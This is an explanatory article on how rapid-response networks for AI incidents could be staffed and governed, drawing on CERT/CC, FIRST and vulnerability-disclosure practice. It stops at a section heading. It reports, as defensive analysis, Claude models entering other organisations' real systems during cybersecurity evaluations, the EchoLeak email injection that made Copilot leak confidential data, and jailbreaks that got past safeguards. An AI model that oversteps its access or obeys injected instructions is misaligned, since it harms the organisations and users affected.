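# Rapid-response expert networks for AI incidents: how they are staffed, governed and tested

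## What an AI incident is and what the first responders must decide

A rapid-response expert network for AI incidents is a group of specialists, usually from several organisations, who agree in advance to work together when an AI system causes harm or seems about to. Computer security has had similar emergency teams since the late 1980s, and the World Health Organization coordinates a network for disease outbreaks. AI has no permanent network like these. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

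The work starts with triage, a first expert judgment on whether a report is real, how severe it is, who must be told and what to do at once. A small case from 2026 shows what that involves. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item that gives only one side of the story, a security researcher worked with members of the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University and found seven jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Two of them worked on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researcher reported both, and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher tried one of them again with the same prompts, and it worked. The researcher says the company did not answer.

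### Incident, hazard, near miss, flaw

By a widely borrowed definition, what the researcher found is not yet an AI incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew up that definition for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

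- injury or other harm to people's health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition is broad. Misuse counts as use, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and training a model on copyrighted text could be an incident even before the model is deployed. Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and a disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

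An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Near misses, which could have become incidents but did not, count as hazards. So a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone is a hazard, and a serious one if its output could plausibly help somebody kill. Later documents add terms such as "control incident", from a 2026 US definition.

The OECD's terms describe events and include no word for the defect behind an event. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) calls such a defect a flaw, defined as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The term is broader than "vulnerability", which security specialists use for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that gives one ethnic group worse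 advice than another has a flaw but perhaps no vulnerability. The drawback of the broader term is that it depends on what the developer declared the model to be for, which people can dispute. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is worth acting on.

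### Is the report real?

An engineer confirms an ordinary software bug by running the program on the same input and checking that it fails again. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that this method is unreliable for AI because the same input may produce different outputs and the fault may not be in any single line of code.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the output changes by putting 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each word is). Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5 to 12 per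 cent of the labels changed between seeds. Larsen attributes these remaining changes to rounding effects in the hardware and inconsistency in the labelling model.

Those percentages probably do not carry over to Claude. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), the requests used no jailbreak tricks, and requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than the rest. But the problem is general. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A tester would need 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. So a company that wrote "resolved" after a handful of refusals and a researcher who later got the prompt to work could both be reporting honestly.

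The reporter and the developer could also have tested different systems. Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, and Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer fixes a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it, so outsiders cannot tell a false report from a flaw that was quietly fixed. Cattell and colleagues propose an automated process for verifying reports and an independent panel to settle disputes between reporter and developer.

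The developer is much better placed to find out, because it holds the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs when an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser, does damage. The list includes:

- the user's prompts and the developer's standing instructions to the model
- the model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions
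- the exact version, temperature and random seed
- a record of what each tool did and returned
- for a reconstruction, access to the same model in the same environment

Hardly any of this information is public, and companies delete some of it after a set period. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they did not store inputs or outputs.

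EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could work out from the public advisories what had happened, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Without knowing this, an outsider cannot properly judge whether the fix was adequate.

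Grading the evidence is a partial remedy. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses three levels. Level A covers attributable statements from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B covers reputable reporting that attributes its claims, and Level C covers inference or unverified synthesis. The Greek jailbreak story is Level B at best. Level A evidence can also be weak, because it includes a company's account of its own accident, and the study acknowledges that participants wrote much of the record it relies on.

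### How bad is it?

Ordinary security teams rate severity by technical damage, such as how many records leaked. With AI, the same error can be trivial or deadly depending on who receives it. Microsoft, for example, contrasts inaccurate trivia with inaccurate medical guidance. Responders therefore want a severity scale, a published rule for setting the level of urgency based on the facts of an incident.

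In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the scale, modelled on the scoring system already used in software security, rates a jailbreak by how much capability the user gains, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that extracts information available in any library should rate low for capability gain, even if the output is embarrassing. One that works across many dangerous subjects, and that a novice can copy and paste, should rate high for scope and ease of deployment.

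*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader rule on ten real and constructed incidents. The rule is a flowchart of eight criteria with three possible results: escalate (the incident needs international coordination), alert (share information or offer support) or discard. It did well on sudden, individually severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well on harm that accumulates. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but all the images together rated 4 or 5. The flowchart caught this case only because one of its criteria groups incidents with a shared root cause. Ten incidents chosen by the flowchart's designers are a limited test, though the weakness they found is plausible.

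For a jailbreak report, the most useful idea from Gomez and colleagues is that some events should trigger escalation before any harm occurs. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control by the developer all go straight to "escalate". They justify this for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its result. A dangerous jailbreak can fit that description, since the developer sees the model's answer but not what the user does with it. They criticize the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 for requiring, in most cases, that harm has already happened.

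### Whom to tell, and what to do today

The Greek story involved seven jailbreaks, which worked on several companies' models. The researcher told Anthropic about the two that worked on Claude. An interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small open models and that then worked unchanged on the most advanced ones. But an attack that works on one model may fail on another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported running the same attacks on four leading models. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone has to check a reported technique on each model, which means giving it to several competing companies, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

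In incidents involving AI agents, the developer may be the first to find out, and the people it should then tell include the victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* gives an example. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered other organisations' real systems.

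As for what to do, there may be no patch. Cattell and colleagues note that repairing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, none of which anyone does in an afternoon. Microsoft's answer is to work in stages:

| When | What the responders do |
|---|---|
| First hour | Block the known inputs, switch on content filters, restrict access |
| First 24 hours | Extend the blocks to variants of the same technique |
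| Following days or weeks | Repair the classifiers or the model itself |

This order lets responders contain an incident before they have diagnosed it. Microsoft adds a watch period after each stage, because one clean test proves little, and warns against treating the early block lists as a lasting fix. A reporter who is told only that an incident is "resolved" cannot tell what has been done, since the word could mean any row of that table.

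A lasting repair needs a diagnosis, and with agents people disagree about whether to blame the model or its surroundings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to both a failure of operational security and two faults in the model's behaviour (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). The diagnosis also determines whom to call, because network engineers handle the security failure and the people who train the model handle its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues urge caution about reading intent into an agent. They sort its errors into observation, understanding, decision and action without assuming a human-like mind, and they point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its behaviour.

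### Recording incidents and responding to them

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but they are not response systems. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose founder, Sean McGregor, modelled it on aviation safety records. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so it lists as incidents near misses that the OECD would class as hazards. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in March 2025, nearly all of them from the press. Aviation databases draw on the work of investigators who examine the wreckage, whereas the AI Incident Database has editors who review submissions. In 2023 the editors began recording whether the companies involved had publicly acknowledged an incident, and they found acknowledgements for only 5.8 per cent of new incidents.

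The OECD's monitor is even more automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. The page gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The software runs once a day on events one to four days old, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. The OECD has also developed a standard form for incident reports with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) states that the form offers no specific guidance on corrective action after an incident.

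These records are useful for spotting patterns over months or years, but someone with a working jailbreak needs an organization that can retest the model, reach the company's engineers the same night and warn the company's competitors.

### Who takes the call

Four kinds of institution could do that.

**A company team** works for the developer or for a business that uses the model. It has the logs and can switch systems off. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a slide deck from Google's Trust & Safety division, describes the team's job as assembling the responders, notifying executives, keeping one authoritative record and setting priorities.

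**A coordination centre** takes reports from anyone, passes them to whoever can fix the problem and helps decide when to tell the public. It usually depends on the developer's cooperation.

**A roster of outside experts** is a list of vetted people a company, centre or government can call on at short notice. They bring rare skills and some independence from the developer, but they have other jobs and see only what the organisation that calls them in shows them.

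A public investigator with legal powers, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board in aviation, can compel evidence and publish what it finds. Its full investigations commonly take a year or more.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. Three problems arise whoever runs the body.

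Experts must be able to sustain the work, since AI incidents arrive without warning and responders may spend days reading harmful output. Microsoft recommends rotation, breaks and peer support, and admits that these reduce a team's capacity. Experts may also have conflicts of interest, which are ties of money, employment, access or reputation that could bias their judgment. These conflicts are hard to avoid when the people who know a model best tend to work for its developer, are paid by it or need its permission to study the model. Responders must also balance speed against rigor. Microsoft wants at least one containment measure ready to run within 60 minutes, while 29 clean retests, on the right version and with the logs available, can take much longer.

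## Computer emergency response teams, from the Morris worm to AI

The oldest coordination centre for computer emergencies dates from December 1988, a month after the Morris worm. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Robert Morris, a computer science graduate student, meant this one as a harmless experiment, and it began to spread on 2 November. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, describes how it exploited both software flaws and "trusted" connections that asked for no password. The worm kept machines running certain versions of the Unix operating system so busy that they could not do their own work or pass on traffic. *Computer Security* (GAO, 1989), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, estimated that it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. Most sites had removed the worm within two days.

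### An informal network and its limits

Nobody was in charge of the response to the Morris worm. Computer scientists at universities and research centres worked around the clock, emailing and phoning one another and holding meetings over speakerphone. They could not always tell whether a supposed patch was another virus, or whether a caller was really at MIT. They got through it mainly because they knew each other, and some of them said afterwards that "the 'old boy' network worked".

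It worked for its members, but many other users did not know how to report the problem, or to whom. GAO identified three weaknesses: the internet had no focal point for security, some sites protected themselves poorly, and the people who wrote fixes had trouble distributing them and getting them installed. Email was also a poor channel for warnings because it travelled over the network the worm had clogged.

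DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the internet, asked the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to run a permanent centre. According to Slayton and Clarke, the two sides had only "a handshake agreement". The Defense Department announced the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) on 6 December, and it received its first call that night. By the end of the first week its head, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

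Such a small staff made sense because the centre was never meant to solve every problem itself. DARPA (1988) argued in its press release that there were too many kinds of network and computer for any one organisation to have all the necessary expertise in-house. The centre would maintain a network of contacts and connect them in an emergency. The contacts were to include technical experts, site managers, government officials, people in industry, senior executives and investigators. Many of them could authorise somebody to disconnect a system, even though they lacked the skills to analyse a worm.

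Some of the first staff knew nothing about computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who was working for Pethia, answered the phone, took down the details and passed them to colleagues with the right knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw what the job involved and joined too. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Staff covered the phones and email in shifts, day and night, while most of the analysts kept more regular hours. A 1998 CERT/CC handbook described technical experience as desirable in a recruit, but the willingness and ability to follow procedures as far more important.

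An AI response network could divide its work in the same way. The few people who understand a given model's safeguards would not have to answer overnight calls themselves, as long as the people who did knew which expert to wake.

### The WANK worm and the founding of FIRST

CERT/CC was chartered on the assumption that other networks would have their own teams, and the US Department of Energy, NASA and the armed forces soon set them up. The teams' first big test as a group, in October 1989, went badly. A worm called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected computers around the world on DECnet, a type of network with its own protocols. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. Responders later concluded that they would have worked faster if they had had a way to share information "among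 trusted individuals". FIRST adds in its own history that the teams of the time struggled with differences in language, time zone and technical conventions.

AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. If three companies each receive a variant of one jailbreak and describe it in their own terms, each may treat it as a minor local problem.

In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies, and the name suggested that CERT/CC, in Pittsburgh, ran it. In 1992 the members renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. FIRST has no staff of responders and describes its participants as teams that "work together voluntarily".

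### How a team handles a case

The general name for such a body is a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The details vary, but a case usually goes through these steps:

1. Before any incident, the team defines its constituency, meaning the people or organisations it serves, such as the users of a university network. It also settles what authority it has over them. Some teams may disconnect a machine, and others can only give advice.
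2. At intake, somebody takes the report, records who sent it and what they saw, and opens a case.
3. Triage follows, which includes checking whether the report belongs to a case that is already open. (The WANK analysts failed at this check.)
4. The team then coordinates. It contacts the affected sites, the maker of the software, other teams and sometimes the police, and passes to each what they need in order to act.
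5. If people outside the case are at risk, the team issues an advisory, a notice that describes the problem and what to do about it.
6. The team closes the case once the affected parties have contained the problem, and keeps a record in case it returns.

FIRST's membership rules (2023) list much the same activities as separate services, from accepting reports to recovery, and each team declares which ones it offers. Teams inside companies that make products have their own list, which includes reproducing reported flaws and rewarding the people who find them. An AI developer's response team would fit best among these product teams.

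The Melissa virus, which struck on 26 March 1999 and spread faster worldwide than any virus before it, tested these steps across borders. CERT/CC took calls from the Netherlands, Sweden, Singapore, Britain, Qatar, New Zealand and Canada. Japan's national team republished CERT/CC's advisory in Japanese, and the team for Germany's academic network sent it to a mailing list. It was harder to find out how much damage the virus had done. FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and assemble a global summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German team, told Slayton and Clarke that "most of the global map was blank".

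The written standard for speed is modest. Under the maturity model that FIRST uses to assess teams, a person should react to another team's report within two working days, though FIRST does not require this for membership. A report that arrives on a Friday evening may therefore wait until Tuesday. Microsoft has a far more demanding target for AI incidents, which is to have at least one containment measure ready within an hour, but it is acting on its own systems and does not have to persuade others to act, as a centre does.

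### Writing down what a team does and what it may share

As the number of response teams grew in the 1990s, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, drew up rules for teams dealing with people they did not know. It published them in June 1998 as RFC 2350, *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response*. Under these rules, a team should state publicly whom it serves, which organisation it belongs to, what authority it acts under and which types of incident it handles. It should also set up a secure way to communicate and, preferably, a web page with this information. FIRST now requires its members to provide a similar service description, with contact details, hours of service and the team's policy on disclosing information.

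If every AI company had such a page, a researcher with a working jailbreak could check before reporting it whether the company counts jailbreaks as incidents, how soon somebody will reply and who else will see the report.

For individual messages, teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* traces it to a British government centre for protecting infrastructure, which created it in 1999. FIRST took over the work of standardising it in 2015. The definitions in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* amount to this:

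| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, for example the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must first get explicit permission from the source. The source may add further restrictions and is responsible for making sure recipients understand the labels.

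Anyone sharing a jailbreak would need to watch two of the defaults. Plain AMBER lets recipients inform their clients, so a cloud company that received a dangerous prompt under that label could pass it to customers who needed it to protect themselves. A sender who doesn't want that has to use AMBER+STRICT. If nobody has defined the "community" for GREEN, it means the cybersecurity and defence community by default, which would exclude many of the people who study AI models.

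The labels depend on recipients to follow them. FIRST says that they are not a formal classification scheme and should not affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public agency might have to release a document whatever its label. The protocol also does not cover encryption or licensing, which a company would have to arrange separately before sharing details of an unreleased model.

### Vetting new members

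FIRST relied on sponsorship from the start, because existing members could not be sure from a written standard alone that a newcomer would follow it. In 1992 a candidate needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee.

Under FIRST's current rules, joining takes 15 steps and about seven months. A team first finds two full members to sponsor it, and the primary sponsor should come from outside the team's parent organisation. The team scores itself against a maturity model, and FIRST sets minimum scores on 11 items, including the team's mandate, authority and code of conduct. The primary sponsor then visits in person or by video, examines the team's processes and tools, and writes a report. FIRST's secretariat and membership committee check the application, all member teams can object, and the board votes.

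FIRST advises candidates to seek sponsors among teams they have already worked with. These sponsors have some evidence of how the candidate behaves, but this also makes entry harder for a team with no contacts in the network. FIRST "strongly recommends" that members respect its code of ethics and the Traffic Light Protocol, but requires neither.

European teams wanted more, and first tried EuroCERT, a central coordination service that ran from 1997 to 1999. Slayton and Clarke report that some teams found it too "top-down" and felt it competed with their own work. The teams also disagreed about whether it should only relay messages or respond to incidents itself. As its funding ran out, its principal operator took a job at the network equipment company Cisco, and EuroCERT shut down.

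Its replacement was much narrower. From September 2000 the Trusted Introducer service listed teams that it recognised as legitimate and, for a fee, accredited those whose practices it had checked. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic network's team, had written the report that proposed the service. Their companies submitted the only bid to run it and were still running it in 2020. In a small field, the people who design a scheme can easily end up with the contract to run it. Nothing in Slayton and Clarke's account suggests that the companies ran the service badly, and the research network that commissioned it oversaw it through a review board.

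In 2004, teams in Asia and the Pacific chose a lighter procedure for admitting members to their regional network. A new team became a general member if nobody on the steering committee objected within seven days, and it could later seek full membership through sponsors.

Only the seven-day scheme could admit anyone during an incident, and it did so by checking very little. A network that might need a specialist in biological weapons or in a particular model's internals therefore has to find and vet that person beforehand.

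### Size, money and staff

FIRST had 21 teams when the US standards agency announced it in March 1993, five of them from outside the United States. By September 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American, and companies had become the largest group, with 39 per cent of the membership. FIRST (2017) counted 387 teams in 83 countries. Monash University's *FIRST Membership*, an undated page, gives more than 695 members in 105 countries, and FIRST now puts the total above 700. That total includes liaison members, who are individuals according to FIRST's joining page, so the number of teams is somewhat lower.

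Full membership of FIRST costs a team $2,000 a year, plus $800 to apply, according to an undated and possibly old flyer from the organisation. Some teams can get financial help. The main cost is the responders' salaries, which fall to their host organisations, and some hosts have been reluctant to pay. In 1992, three Australian universities asked their government to fund a team after hackers had used the universities' computers to attack American and European government sites. The government refused, but the universities started a team with very little money, and it became the team for all of Australia. Japan's national team, by contrast, had ministry funding from its founding in 1996.

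The history also contains some evidence about workload and turnover. CERT/CC promised round-the-clock service before it had any full-time staff. Ken van Wyk, an early recruit with experience of viruses, left after four years to help build a team at the Defense Department. Stikvoort and Kossakowski both left academic teams for private companies around 1998. Slayton and Clarke write that such careers were not uncommon and that movement between academic, government and commercial work helped the field grow. That is plausible for the field as a whole, but losing people can badly hurt an individual team, as it did EuroCERT. Slayton and Clarke drew on oral histories with seventeen early leaders, most of whom stayed in the profession, and such interviews cannot show how many ordinary analysts burned out and quit.

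### Sanctions and political neutrality

FIRST suspended the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2019. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reported that FIRST acted on legal advice after the United States changed its export rules. The rules posed a problem because, as the Council on Foreign Relations (2019) explained, it was unclear whether the information that members share about attacks counted as a restricted technology export. In a statement quoted by FierceTelecom, FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, urged everyone to help reduce the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders.

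A second case followed in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an entry for 25 March in FIRST's *Press Releases*, the board affirmed that FIRST should be inclusive, with "broad global participation". Three days later, Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended it. In *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), the team objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust" and appealed for impartiality and open cooperation between experts of different countries. Kaspersky gave no reason for the suspension, but the timing suggests that it was related to the invasion.

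In Huawei's case at least, the reason was export law, which FIRST had to obey, and not the team's conduct as responders. Anyone who found a flaw in Huawei equipment that week could no longer use FIRST's channels to reach the people best placed to repair it. An AI network with both American and Chinese developers as members would face the same legal question whenever it circulated a jailbreak or details of a model's weaknesses, and it would do well to get an answer from governments before an emergency.

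### The AI team at Carnegie Mellon

The Software Engineering Institute, which still houses CERT/CC, has also extended the model to AI. Its staff decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, and that November the institute launched the AI Security Incident Response Team, or AISIRT. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's role is to analyse and respond to threats and security incidents that arise from AI and machine learning, and to lead research on how to do this and how to reduce vulnerabilities. Its work ranges from commercial and lifestyle products to infrastructure, defence and national security, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software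 Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023). Two of the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their early lessons in 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting.

The remit covers a broad range of systems but a narrower range of harms, because it concerns security. A hijacked assistant or a stolen model clearly falls within it. A chatbot's biased advice could be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, but it is not obviously a security team's responsibility.

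Jailbreaks are closer to the team's main work, and people at Carnegie Mellon were working on them in 2026. Members of the university's emergency response team worked with the researcher in the Greek news story. A university institute can retest a prompt and put a researcher in touch with the right engineer, but it cannot order a company to fix its model.

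## Software vulnerability disclosure and its extension to AI flaws

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed interval. CERT/CC cannot order a software company to fix its product, but it can publish the flaw. Since 2000 it has told companies in advance when it will publish, and other researchers have adopted similar rules.

### One flaw from report to publication

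Suppose a researcher discovers that a stranger can take over a popular photo server by sending it a malformed picture. The researcher (the "finder") tells the company or project that makes the software (the "vendor") how to reproduce the fault. If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors use the same code, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report and then decides whether to take the case. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff have no time.

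An embargo then begins, during which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. The vendor reproduces the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. Companies that repackage the software receive the patch early to prepare their own versions. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. The analysts had no such label for the WANK worm in 1989, and they failed to see that they all had the same worm.

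On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, and the CVE record becomes public. The last step in CERT/CC's sequence is an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Users then have to install the patch before attackers compare the old and new versions and work out what it fixes.

### How long to wait

CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule. The centre may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing a technical standard. The 45-day period is meant to balance the public's need to know about the danger with vendors' need for time to respond. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security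 training organisation, objected at the time that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", as Government Technology reported.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Its *90+30 policy* also allows a 14-day grace period for a patch that is nearly ready, and cuts the 90 days to seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. The 90-day limit gives vendors time for difficult fixes but keeps them from delaying indefinitely. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* quoted the team's figure, from about 2020, that vendors fixed 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported in time. This doesn't prove that the deadline made vendors work faster, but it suggests that 90 days was usually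 enough.

AI has made both the secrecy and the 30 days for patching harder to rely on. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in the website software WordPress in about ten hours, with about $25 of computing. Demonstrations of the attack circulated within hours of the patch, and real attacks began within two days.

### A score and a decision tree

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. An analyst answers set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs a password, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published method converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical.

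The score describes the flaw but doesn't tell a particular hospital or ministry what to do about it. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute designed a decision tree for that purpose, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The version that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses has four possible results:

- Track: fix the flaw on the normal schedule
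- Track*: the same, but watch closely for changes
- Attend: involve supervisors and fix it sooner than usual
- Act: involve the organisation's leaders and fix it as soon as possible

PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that became public in October 2026, is a useful example. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that both flaws scored 9.2. For the more dangerous one, which could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in, a public health service might have answered the tree's questions like this on the eve of the patch:

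| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting it? | No | No working exploit is public, and nobody has confirmed a successful attack |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Yes | It works over the network and needs no password |
| How much control does it give? | Total | The attacker can run code of their choice |
| How much depends on the system? | A great deal | Patients use the website to get urgent care |

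The result is Attend, and reliable evidence of real attacks would change it to Act. For a website of medium importance, the same evidence would move the result from Track straight to Act, although the CVSS base score would still be 9.2. The result therefore depends heavily on whether somebody can confirm that attacks are succeeding, and people disagreed about this in the PHP2Shell case.

### Shared records and overloaded teams

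MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue under contract to the US government, warned on 15 April 2025 that its funding would expire the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), the website would have stayed up, but nobody would have added new entries. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension was for 11 months, according to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*. CISA's Matt Hartman later denied that money had been short and blamed "a contract administration issue".

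The CVE programme, on which defenders worldwide relied, had come within hours of losing its contract with its only sponsor. Members of its board responded by launching a non-profit CVE Foundation to make the programme more independent, as Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) noted. The government kept the programme, however. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO, 2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to unnamed sources, the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. The article also quoted minutes of a January 2026 board meeting at which members heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March".

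The NVD's staff, at the US standards agency NIST, add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, and in early 2024 they fell far behind. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for every record, after submissions grew 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. A flaw in an obscure product may therefore have a CVE number but no assessment from NIST.

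Vendors have their own queues of vulnerability reports. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws. AI then made it easy to produce long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. LWN, a Linux news site, described how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried to stop them. He used a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but it worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its bounty in January 2026 and moved reports to GitHub, a code-hosting site, from February, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

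Stenberg didn't object to AI as such. A blog round-up, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, notes that he knew of more than a hundred good reports made with AI's help. False reports were the problem because they took almost no effort to send but a lot of time to rule out, and the bounty gave people a reason to keep trying.

PHP's security team also receives many reports that don't lead to a published vulnerability. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counted 15 published CVEs between 1 July and mid-October, against 106 reports the team closed as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. There was still a backlog. The team uses an OpenAI model to check claims and group duplicates, but a person tries to reproduce each report and makes the decision. A centre for AI flaws would need this kind of staffing from the start, because anyone can submit a chatbot's strange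 answer as a flaw.

### PHP2Shell and the broken embargo

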